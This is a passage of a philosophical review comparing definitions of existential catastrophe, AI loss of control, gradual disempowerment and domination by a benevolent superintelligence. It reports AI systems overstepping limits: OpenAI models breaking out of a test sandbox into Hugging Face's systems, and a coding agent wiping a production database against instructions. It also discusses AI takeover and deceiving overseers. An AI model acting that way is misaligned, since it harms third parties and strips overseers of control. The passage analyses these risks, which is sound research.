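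The remaining possibility is that potential means what is likely, with each future weighted by its probability. On this reading, the dictatorship destroys about 99% of humanity's potential, which seems right. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is just expected value, and that it would be less confusing to call it that.

### Catastrophe as lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". They use "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world. Expected value is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability, summed over all futures.

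Their example is also a world regime that people have a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition does not settle whether the regime's takeover is an existential catastrophe. It seems odd to deny that it is, but also odd to insist that it is if people later escape, since the loss was then not permanent.

An example with invented numbers shows how expected value resolves this. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, while extinction and permanent dictatorship are each worth 0. If humanity has an 80% chance of flourishing, its future has an expected value of 80. A regime then takes over, leaving people a 10% chance of escaping and regaining their old prospects, so the expected value falls to 0.1 × 80 = 8. Later, it either drops to 0 because the hope of escape disappears or returns to 80 because people escape.

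| Event | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regime takes over | 80 | 8 | −90% |
| The hope of escape disappears | 8 | 0 | −100% |
| People escape | 8 | 80 | +900% |

The takeover is an existential catastrophe whatever happens next. Losing the hope of escape would be another, although it would destroy 8 points, compared with 72 for the takeover. Escape would be what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that leaves "much more expected value after the event than before". Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of such an event, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe. The origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe, since it may have made the planet's future far more valuable.

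Greaves suggests that "a large fraction" might mean 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. With a 40% chance of escape, the takeover would reduce expected value from 80 to 32, a loss of 60%, which would count as a catastrophe only under the 50% threshold.

Measuring a loss as a percentage also requires a zero point. If we added 1,000 points to the value of every future, the same takeover would be a loss of less than 7%. Greaves therefore sets zero at the value of a world in which humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. A future of mass suffering worth −40 would then be a loss of 150%, worse than the 100% loss from extinction. This baseline makes sense only if extinction would be an enormous loss. Greaves acknowledges that some people doubt this, including some who give far more weight to suffering than to happiness.

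Whether a good result counts as a eucatastrophe depends on how likely it was beforehand. Suppose that building superintelligence safely leads to a future worth 100 and that failing leads to one worth 10. At even odds, the expected value is 55, so success adds 45 and failure removes 45. If success is 95% likely, the expected value is already 95.5. Failure would still destroy about 90% of that, but success would add less than 5%. An optimist and a pessimist could therefore disagree about whether the same safe arrival of superintelligence was a eucatastrophe.

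### Bad news and bad events

Carlsmith objects that, under the expected-value definition, mere bad news could count as a catastrophe. Suppose the value of the future is proportional to how much of the universe people can settle, and astronomers announce that the universe is a tenth of the size everyone had believed. People's estimate of the future's expected value falls from 80 to 8, as it did when the regime took over. But the announcement hasn't harmed anyone or taken away anything humanity had.

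Cotton-Barratt and Ord can reply that they mean objective probabilities. The universe was always small, so the expected value was already 8 before the astronomers' discovery. But it is hard to say which probabilities are objective. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1, and no event could lower the future's expected value. Greaves considers using the chances that belong to ordinary descriptions of the world, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the risk of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. That would require deciding which level of description sets the chances.

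Greaves prefers to keep the probabilities our evidence supports and to separate what an event causes from what it reveals. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, and only its inner circle knows. The public's evidence supports a 20% probability that this has happened. The future is worth 80 if the regime is not permanent and 0 if it is, so the expected value is 0.8 × 80 = 64. The public then discovers the secret.

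If we update on the discovery, the expected value falls from 64 to 0, and the discovery looks like a catastrophe. Greaves instead uses counterfactual imaging, which means working out, for each world that might be the actual one, what would happen if the discovery occurred there. In worlds where the regime is permanent, the public would learn the truth. In the others, the evidence would be misleading, and the regime could still fall. Because the discovery doesn't make the regime permanent in any world, the probability of permanence stays at 20% and the expected value at 64. The discovery is only evidence of the catastrophe, which was the takeover itself. The same method works for the astronomers' announcement, which doesn't make the universe any smaller.

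This answers the objection, but few people could apply the resulting definition without training. It also doesn't settle whether a poor chance of recovery counts as a loss. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that it does not, because a low chance of recovery does not prove that a collapse is irreversible. If people escaped the regime, Sienicki and Sienicki would say that it had created a grave risk of an existential outcome that did not happen. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would say that a catastrophe had happened and a eucatastrophe had made up for it. Sienicki and Sienicki's approach fits the ordinary meaning of losing better, but it means that people living under the regime might never know whether they had lost.

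### Four cases

Suppose a superintelligence kills everyone and then breaks down, leaving nothing intelligent behind. This is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, and by the expected-value definition if the future was likely to be good. It is also the hardest outcome to bring about. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a process able to devastate global institutions would need some further mechanism to kill every survivor, because people live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees.

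Under these definitions, the death of every human being might not be an existential catastrophe if the machines outlive us and thrive. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and Ord extends the word to any new kinds of moral agents that we create. Most people will find this result monstrous, but "existential catastrophe" refers to the long-run future, so one can condemn the killing of eight billion people without believing that it left the future worthless.

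Much would depend on what the successors were like. Bostrom would call a future with unconscious successors flawed, since it would be rich and capable but might contain nobody who could enjoy it. Greaves adds that unconscious machines could still create large numbers of happy beings of some other kind. Sienicki and Sienicki define human extinction as the end of *Homo sapiens*. They count it as an existential outcome because they assume that humanity's prospects would end with the species, but they accept that the classification would need revising if successors could preserve those prospects. There is also disagreement about how much AI successors would be worth.

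People might also survive in comfort but permanently lose their influence over civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. A large, healthy and prosperous population could be permanently disempowered, while the survivors of a war that killed most people might be able to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the loss of influence has to be extensive enough to curtail humanity's future, which requires judging which forms of influence matter. For Bostrom, whether this comfortable world is an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the possible value it realises.

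*Democratising Risk* objects to such judgements. It argues that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to one group's values, and that researchers should study the risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. The warning is fair, since few people write these definitions and they have much in common. But it is hard to see how anyone could recognise a catastrophe that kills nobody without some view of what it destroys. Greaves observes that the only purely descriptive definitions so far are limited to extinction, so they leave out permanent dictatorship.

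Another problem is that a slow decline may include no single event to call the catastrophe. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom calls it a "whimper" when an advanced civilisation gradually but irrevocably loses the things we value. Gradual disempowerment, in which people cede their influence to AI little by little, could be a case. Suppose the expected value of the future falls by 5% a year. After 45 years it has lost 90%, but no single year has taken a large fraction. Greaves discusses a version of the definition that avoids this problem by comparing the expected value at two dates, so that a catastrophe can occur over the whole 45 years.

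Bostrom suggests that near-term choices may put civilisation on a track that leads inevitably to a whimper. Expected value would then drop when people made the choice, perhaps generations before anyone noticed the decline. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* explains that the term "existential catastrophe" covers such slow-moving cases. It quotes Ord, whose central concern about climate change is what our actions now could lead to, rather than humanity ending this century. But if people could have stopped the decline at any point, there may be no single moment at which they lost.

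### Carlsmith's premise on disempowerment

Carlsmith gives a six-step argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He assigns each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
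3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, although by May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The last premise is a judgement about how much the future would be worth, while the others are predictions about machines, companies and governments. Someone who accepted his other figures but gave the last premise 50% would get less than 3%.

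Carlsmith, following Ord, loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take. Losing power to AI would not have this effect if the AI systems went on to create a good future by themselves. Carlsmith therefore supports his premise that losing power would be an existential catastrophe mostly by giving reasons to doubt that they would create one.

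Carlsmith rejects one reason for optimism, the idea that all sufficiently intelligent beings come to want the same things, perhaps because those things are objectively right. Making a machine that tries to lose at chess more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty. He finds it harder to assess whether intelligent agents learn to cooperate because it benefits them, but the atrocities that intelligent and strategic people have committed are not encouraging. Agents also gain less from cooperating when they are much more powerful than others, as the AI systems would be in this scenario.

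He allows for other reasons to be optimistic. The systems might be conscious and happy, satisfy many preferences of their own, or share some of our values, and any of these could mean the future loses less value than he expects. He says he has not thought about the premise very much, so the 95% is best read as a first guess.

The premise covers only disempowerment that people did not intend. Carlsmith does not think humans have a deep right to rule over the AI systems they build, and he believes that sharing power with them may ultimately be right, provided people choose it deliberately and knowingly. This condition fits awkwardly with his definition. Two futures could be identical from now on except that people chose one and had the other forced on them. If only the value of the future counts, either both are catastrophes or neither is, unless being able to choose is valuable in itself.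 The better defence of the condition is that a careful choice is evidence that the future will go well, because people who understood the alternatives would be less likely to hand power to systems that would waste it.

### The test case

Humans survive in the world of 2050, so anyone who equates existential catastrophe with extinction would say that humanity has not lost. Sienicki and Sienicki would ask whether people have a realistic way to regain control, however good their houses and medical treatments are. The AI systems grant most requests, and people could ask them to return the armed forces and the courts to human control. If the systems would agree, the disempowerment is not permanent. If they would always refuse, and the loss is grave enough to curtail humanity's future, humanity has reached an existential endpoint even though people live in comfort.

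If potential means the best future still open, humanity has lost nothing, because the AI systems could choose that future tomorrow. Bostrom would ask what they will actually do over the coming ages. If they keep humanity comfortable for ever and never attempt anything more, this world may realise only a small part of what was possible. That would make it a flawed realisation, even though everyone in 2050 is richer than anyone is today.

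The expected-value definition compares the world of 2050 with humanity's prospects just before the AI systems took control. Suppose that world's future is worth 30 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 100. If humanity's prospects had been worth 60, humanity has lost half their value, which is a catastrophe on the more lenient threshold. If they had been worth 10, their value has tripled. Someone who had shared Yudkowsky's expectation of a total loss would have to call the same world a eucatastrophe.

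Carlsmith's premise applies if the systems seized power, and on his figures this world is then very probably a catastrophe. The premise does not apply if people knowingly voted to hand over power, though Bostrom would be less reassured by the vote. He imagines a reliable genie that grants humanity one wish for its future, and argues that people could all agree on a wish and still choose a dismally flawed future that looked like the best one available.

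## Losing control

Loss of control looks easier to establish than existential catastrophe, because it concerns who can still change the course of events, while calling a future an existential catastrophe requires judging what that future is worth. But people use the phrase "loss of control" in two ways. Most writers on AI risk mean that people can no longer direct, correct or switch off an AI system. Others mean that people can no longer get what they care about, such as food, fair trials or a government that answers to them, even if no AI system has disobeyed.

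People can lose control of an AI system or of the outcomes that depend on it, and either loss can happen without the other. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule its operations. If the system ignores instructions and nobody can switch it off, the hospital has lost control of the AI, although patients may still get their operations on time. If the system follows every instruction but the staff forget how to schedule without it, the hospital still controls the AI but has little control over whether patients get care, because a single outage could leave them untreated.

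### Losing control of AI systems

The International AI Safety Report is a regular review of the evidence by experts from many countries, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its 2025 edition defined loss of control as scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) presents this alongside a much broader definition from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

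An example from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, shows how much the two definitions differ. An AI coding system wiped a production database despite instructions not to change anything. Read literally, the European definition covers this event, because people had failed to direct the system reliably. The Safety Report's definition doesn't, because regaining control was simple.

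The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed the wording to require that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The new wording covers a case that Stix and colleagues had said "no clear path" might or might not include, in which people could regain control but only with terrible losses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency plans on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It adds in a footnote that an irreversible loss would not always mean extinction, but would probably lock in a worse future indefinitely.

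Other definitions set a much lower threshold. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) says developers lose control as soon as they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says that even a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a loss of control event. A low threshold gives early warning but makes loss of control a routine occurrence. Reserving the term for disasters avoids this, but there may be little left to do by the time an event qualifies.

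The Safety Report also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In an active loss, AI systems undermine human oversight, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor them or resisting shutdown. This would require systems that can undermine control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. In a passive loss, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they stop exercising control. The report's section on loss of control covers only active cases, so readers usually take its definition to mean an AI that rebels, although the wording doesn't require this.

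### A scale of severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers have in mind when they discuss loss of control. They found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They plotted these 12 by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing, which includes stopping both the AI system and whatever process it has set off.

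The graph has three regions:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it easily. The authors do not regard it as loss of control at all.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but containment is possible.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion of damage. This is $1 billion adjusted for inflation, the minimum cost at which a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The boundary between bounded and strict loss is existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell between the two boundaries, and the other four ended in extinction.

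The scale scores severity and persistence from the same estimate of economic damage, so its second axis adds no information. Scores are logarithmic, running from 0 for $1 of damage to 100 for $550 trillion. Damage of $1.4 billion scores 62, and each tenfold increase adds almost 7 points. Because an event's severity and persistence scores are always equal, every scenario lies on one diagonal line. A catastrophe that ended in a day and a mild condition that lasted forever should both be far from that line, but the method cannot place them there.

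The authors acknowledge that economic damage is an imperfect proxy and that severity and persistence need not match. They leave out human disempowerment because its effects are too uncertain to estimate. That is reasonable for a report meant to help governments prepare for emergencies, but the scale therefore doesn't cover the possibility that people lose control while the economy grows.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

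Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject seldom explain what control is before discussing its loss. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve those goals reliably. By this definition, a lottery winner wasn't in control of winning, because no one can win reliably without cheating, and humanity isn't in control of the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever people do.

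This definition is about whether someone can decide what they want and then get it. It doesn't mention control over anything else, so giving orders to an AI system may or may not be involved. Chin and colleagues argue that deciding what you want and getting it requires four things. One of their recurring examples, a company that delivers parcels by truck, can illustrate all four.

The company must first be able to set goals and change them. If it has promised delivery by Friday and bad weather closes the road, it may send the parcels by another route, delay them, or cancel the delivery because the alternatives cost too much. If it could only keep trying to deliver by truck by Friday, it would have lost some control, even though it had a clear goal.

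It also needs a working control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. The company might track its trucks, have a dispatcher choose new routes, and send the routes to the drivers. The loop fails if any part fails, so even an excellent dispatcher can't choose good routes if the tracking data arrive a day late.

A functioning loop may still be unable to handle the conditions it faces. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called the necessary capacity "requisite variety", a range of responses wide enough to deal with the disturbances the environment produces. For the company, this could mean spare trucks, extra drivers before Christmas, and enough time to react. Chin and colleagues distinguish between what a system can do and what it will do. For example, spare trucks don't help if the company's rules forbid the dispatcher to use them.

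Finally, the goals of the people and machines that do the work must fit the company's own. A driver who wants a bonus for punctual deliveries has a suitable goal. If the driver also wants to learn the guitar, that is irrelevant as long as they practice after work. The company can leave the steering to its drivers because it can use pay and rules to make their choices serve its purpose.

Nobody meets all four requirements perfectly, so control comes in degrees. Any goal may go unmet, sensors and decisions can be wrong, no organisation can prepare for every disturbance, and delegating work means delegating some power. Control also depends on whose goals and which goals are considered. The company may control its deliveries but not its profits, while a driver controls the truck but not the route. Saying that people have lost control to AI is therefore incomplete without saying which people have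 lost control, and of what.

The definition also explains how people could lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence made by AI, and research journals swamped with fake submissions. A court that can't tell real evidence from fake can no longer reliably reach fair verdicts, even if the systems that produced the evidence did exactly what their users asked. AI has created more disturbances than the court can handle. Conversely, people could keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling every AI system, as the company does with its drivers.

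The breadth of this definition is a drawback, because even a blizzard can make the delivery company lose control. Chin and colleagues accept that their kind of loss has existed for a long time and doesn't require anything near superintelligence. Their framework is good at locating a failure but doesn't measure how bad it is. Stix and colleagues' scale grades the damage but leaves out most of the ways it could happen.

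### Losing control without a takeover

Most accounts of humanity losing control involve AI systems that seize power, usually suddenly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence permanently even if no system ever tried to take it. The paper starts with why economies, cultures and states serve human interests, however imperfectly.

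One reason is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The paper gives more weight to another reason. Economies, cultures and states have always needed human work and thought, so they have had to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, the dependence will end. People's deliberate influence will then weaken too, because a strike, for example, puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

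Most people get the money they spend from work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If firms that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, wages will shrink as a share of the economy, and so will the share of production meant for human customers. Wages may be a misleading warning sign, because in a simple model that the paper illustrates, they rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete.

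States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often have less need to answer to the public. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, which limits what any ruler can do, but automated forces might remove that limit. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to write, carry out and interpret the laws.

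Culture has also depended on people, even though nobody employs them to have beliefs. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create, select and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. They could also find out much faster which messages exploit human weaknesses.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that using one of these institutions to correct another would only move the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens who once funded the state would depend on it. The state would gain economic leverage over them just as it came to need them less. Companies enriched by AI would also have the money and motive to influence both the government and public opinion.

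Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than before but have a smaller share of influence. The economy might boom while most of its activity serves purposes unrelated to what humans want. The researchers compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools than ever for making and sharing art but are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose.

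The argument is most convincing about incentives. A company or country can see the danger and still have to adopt AI because its rivals have. The claim that institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed is less convincing. Norway already had a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government has remained answerable to voters. Kulveit and colleagues could respond that Norwegians still pay taxes and staff the state, so Norway has never faced the situation they describe. No country has, which makes the claim hard to check against history.

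The argument also assumes that AI will keep advancing while the institutions around it decay. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says that gradual accounts of this kind share the assumption that technological progress will be uninterrupted. If AI undermined the economies and governments that supply its chips, power and money, its progress might stall before people had lost all their influence. Institutional collapse would still be a bad outcome, but a different one from permanent disempowerment.

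### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved and learned that they were already invalid (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026).

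The definitions give different verdicts on this event:

| Definition | Was it a loss of control? |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No, because regaining control was neither impossible nor, it seems, extremely costly |
| European code of practice, read literally | Yes, because OpenAI failed to direct its models reliably |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* | Yes, because the developer failed to steer its models |
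| Stix and colleagues | No, it was a deviation, unless the damage exceeded about $1.4 billion |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for two companies and some of their goals |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No, because no institution stopped depending on people |

The incident may not count as a loss of control under the European code, because the code refers to losing an ability, and OpenAI may have had that ability and not used it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. CyberScoop reported in August 2026 that the behaviour first emerged more than two months before the breach. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), the company asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the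 events of 7 to 13 July.

Chin and colleagues' framework is the most useful here because it separates the failures. OpenAI's control loop broke down when the company missed warnings or didn't respond to them. Goal alignment also failed, because OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do without endangering anyone, while the models were trying to solve the test. According to Fortune, OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent, but an agent can defeat its developer's purpose without wishing anyone harm. Humanity as a whole lost very little control, but Hugging Face, which had done nothing to set these models loose, lost control for a time of its own goal of keeping its systems secure.

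The July breach, in which a test intended to stay inside one company reached the systems of another, also qualifies an assessment made five months earlier. The Safety Report had said that models showed rudimentary forms of the relevant behaviour in laboratory settings, where they typically failed in basic ways or were caught. The breach still wasn't loss of control under the report's definition, but the gap between a laboratory demonstration and a real incident had become much smaller.

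### The test case

In the world of 2050, no human institution can overrule the AI systems, so they operate outside anyone's control. Whether this world meets the rest of the Safety Report's definition depends on whether the systems would give power back if people asked, as it did for Sienicki and Sienicki. The definition applies equally whether the systems seized power or people voted to give it to them, although the first would be an active loss of control and the second closer to a passive one. Some philosophers argue that a deliberate handoff could be good, and the definition doesn't rule that out.

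Stix and colleagues' scale cannot sensibly score this world. The condition may be permanent, which suggests the highest possible persistence. But both axes are calculated from economic damage, and there is none, because everyone is richer than anyone is today. Their verbal definition of strict loss covers this world only if permanent, comfortable subordination destroys humanity's potential, and the rival accounts of existential catastrophe differ on whether it does.

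In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, people in 2050 are at least relatively disempowered, because they have wealth but no influence. It is less clear whether they are absolutely disempowered. Nobody goes hungry, which suggests they are not, but Kulveit and colleagues also count the loss of any meaningful part in economic decisions as a form of absolute disempowerment. They compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which have food and shelter but no influence over the system that supplies them. By that comparison, a population can be comfortable and still absolutely disempowered. Its comfort would also be less secure than it looks, because the institutions that provide it no longer need anything from the people they serve.

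Under Chin and colleagues' definition, how much control people have depends on the goal. Someone who wants a house or a medical treatment can usually get it by asking, so individuals have considerable control over their private lives, perhaps more than most people have now. They have much less control over anything the systems refuse to do. The delivery company could rely on drivers it didn't directly command because it could pay them and set rules for them. The people of 2050 have nothing to offer the systems and no way to enforce a rule. Some philosophers would call this dependence domination, even if the systems are always kind.

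People might adapt by no longer wanting what the systems won't let them have. If nobody tried to take back the courts or the army, everyone might reach every goal they set and so, on a literal reading of the definition, be fully in control. Chin and colleagues address this by counting the loss of the ability to set goals in some area of life as a loss of control in itself. But an outsider would find it hard to tell a population that had lost this ability from one that was simply content.

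## Subordination to a benevolent AI

Some people would be content to live under AI systems they couldn't overrule, as long as the systems were kind. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, such machines might decide to keep us as pets. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, has said we want to be "the family pet". The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that living this way would be a bad outcome even if the AI systems never mistreated anyone.

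*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) explains why it matters whether living like a superintelligence's pets would count as losing. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because the best case is a safe arrival. If the best case were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, nobody should board, whatever the odds of a crash. Similarly, if a pet's life is the best that superintelligence could offer us, and that counts as losing, we don't need to know the odds of something worse to decide against building it.

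### Power over people and power to act

One party has power over another if it can get the other to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Power to act is the capacity to do a broad range of things, whether or not anyone else is involved. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) uses this distinction to find a gap in the simple argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain in power is another's loss.

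The claim that one party's gain in power is another's loss holds for illegitimate power over people, because nobody can have it without someone else being subject to it. Power to act is different, because several people can gain it at once. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too. Writers who predict that AI systems will seek power mostly mean power to act, since they argue that money and technology help with almost any goal. AI systems could gain a great deal of this power without taking any from people.

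Power over people need not disempower them either. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and careers.

Bales then describes three ways AI could disempower people. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over them. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter, friendships and something worth doing. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

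Each can happen without the other two. Suppose an AI system forces the residents of a town to spend an hour a week maintaining its machines. It answers to nobody, so it dominates them. But they still live well, and the system's goal is too narrow for it to care about the course of civilisation.

An example of incapacitation alone would be thousands of simple systems that each take a little water until a region runs dry. People there could no longer make a decent living, but no system would give them orders, and human governments would still decide the world's future.

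In Bales's example of disenfranchisement, humanity controls most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. People live well and run their own planet. They may have weapons destructive enough to deter any AI from coercing them. But they have no say in most of what civilisation does. Bales accepts that some would not call this disempowerment.

He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI systems. These would have to be much more capable than humans, and some would probably need goals that cover vast scales and long periods. A system that has to make as much money as possible, forever, has a reason to take almost everything and to suppress even minor interference, while one that only has to advise on one share purchase in the next minute needs few resources.

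Ruling people by force would make sense for AI systems only if they were strong enough to overpower humans but still needed human labour or could be harmed by human resistance. Force would also have to work better than trade, which is doubtful because people who are attacked may fight back. A system that did not need people and could not be harmed by them would have little reason to rule them, although it might still take their resources. Bales considers the evidence for such strong assumptions speculative.

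Bales assumes that the AI systems don't care whether humans flourish. If they do care, incapacitation becomes unlikely, but people could still lose their influence over civilisation and live under a power they don't control. Domination in this sense requires only that the systems could impose their will. Bales thinks domination is fairly likely once highly capable systems control armies and economies.

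### The republican argument

The view that an unused power can make people unfree comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy whose leading modern defender is Philip Pettit. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) illustrates the view with a slave whose kindly master never interferes. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, the slave is free. But the master could interfere at any moment, and the slave will probably act with that in mind.

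Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other could make. Freedom therefore requires both that a person's options be open and that there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no effort or penalty.

Sparrow applies this idea to AI. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere in their choices.
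2. A superintelligence would have that capacity, however kind it was.
3. People living under a superintelligence would therefore be unfree.

Interference is "uncontrolled" when the people affected have no reliable way to direct or check it. Sparrow adds that because we should want to be free, we should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The basketball coach seems to be a counterexample to the first premise, since he interferes with the players every day without making them unfree. But the players agreed to this and can presumably leave the team or ask the club to replace him. If they could do neither, even a well-meaning coach would be much more like the slave's master. So power over people can be compatible with their freedom when they control that power, but the coach's good intentions are not enough to keep the players free.

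Bales mentions a contrary view, on which power over people is not domination if they benefit from it. On that view, a benevolent AI could be a good coach even if nobody could dismiss it. Pettit would call such a ruler paternalistic, because it acts on its own interpretation of people's interests and treats their interpretation as inferior.

Another worry is that the first premise makes everyone unfree already, since an army could overthrow most parliaments. But the premise covers only power that can be used "with impunity", and a coup carries risks because soldiers can refuse orders, citizens can resist, and plotters can go to prison. The premise applies most strongly to a superintelligence, which might face no such risks.

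### Could a superintelligence give up the capacity to dominate?

Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that could undermine the second premise. They hold that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because algorithms have no will of their own. Algorithms also apply rules without the moods, hunger and pride that distort human judgement. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that an algorithm may just transmit the will of its creators, in which case people need some control over the creators. The argument also applies better to tax software than to a superintelligence that decides for itself which requests to grant.

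Perhaps engineers could design a superintelligence that was unable to act against human interests. Sparrow agrees that freedom would require this, but he doubts that anyone could do it. He also wonders whether something that cannot form certain desires is really an agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. This resolves the worry about agency but doesn't show that anyone could build such a system.

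In a footnote, Bales raises the possibility that a group of AI systems might create institutions that limit each member's power over humans, for instance if some systems cared about people and wanted to restrain others that didn't. This could protect people from any single system. But if the systems could repeal the rules together without asking anyone, the group would keep the power that each member had given up. People would still be subordinate to the group, just as slaves are still slaves if their owners agree never to whip them.

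Self-binding would do more for freedom if people took part in it. The rules might require a human vote before any change, and rival systems might enforce them against one another. Bales points out that where several systems compete for power, humans could ally with some against others. The second premise is therefore much harder to deny for a single superintelligence than for several that limit one another's power.

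### Domination for the right reasons

Luck grants Sparrow that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but questions whether we should always want to be free of domination. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would also dominate us, since he could interfere in anyone's choices and no one could overthrow him. If Sparrow's argument works, we should all hope that such a God doesn't exist, which many people, including some who don't believe in God, will be reluctant to accept.

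Luck then compares two futures. In both, humanity uses superintelligence to transform itself, becomes decadent, and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one future, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, it can act against them and stops the attack. The second future is better, although its humans are less free. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have while leaving room for a ruler that interferes only when it is right to do so.

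Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some power to dominate their children, because children would otherwise lose the care and intimacy they need. Luck claims only that some domination is permissible, not that adults should be treated like children.

The alien example gives us a reason to want an AI that can prevent atrocities, but not to give it the wider power Sparrow fears, such as running the courts or deciding who gets a house. The example also depends on the reader knowing that the AI's reasons are good, which the people in the story may have no way to check. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

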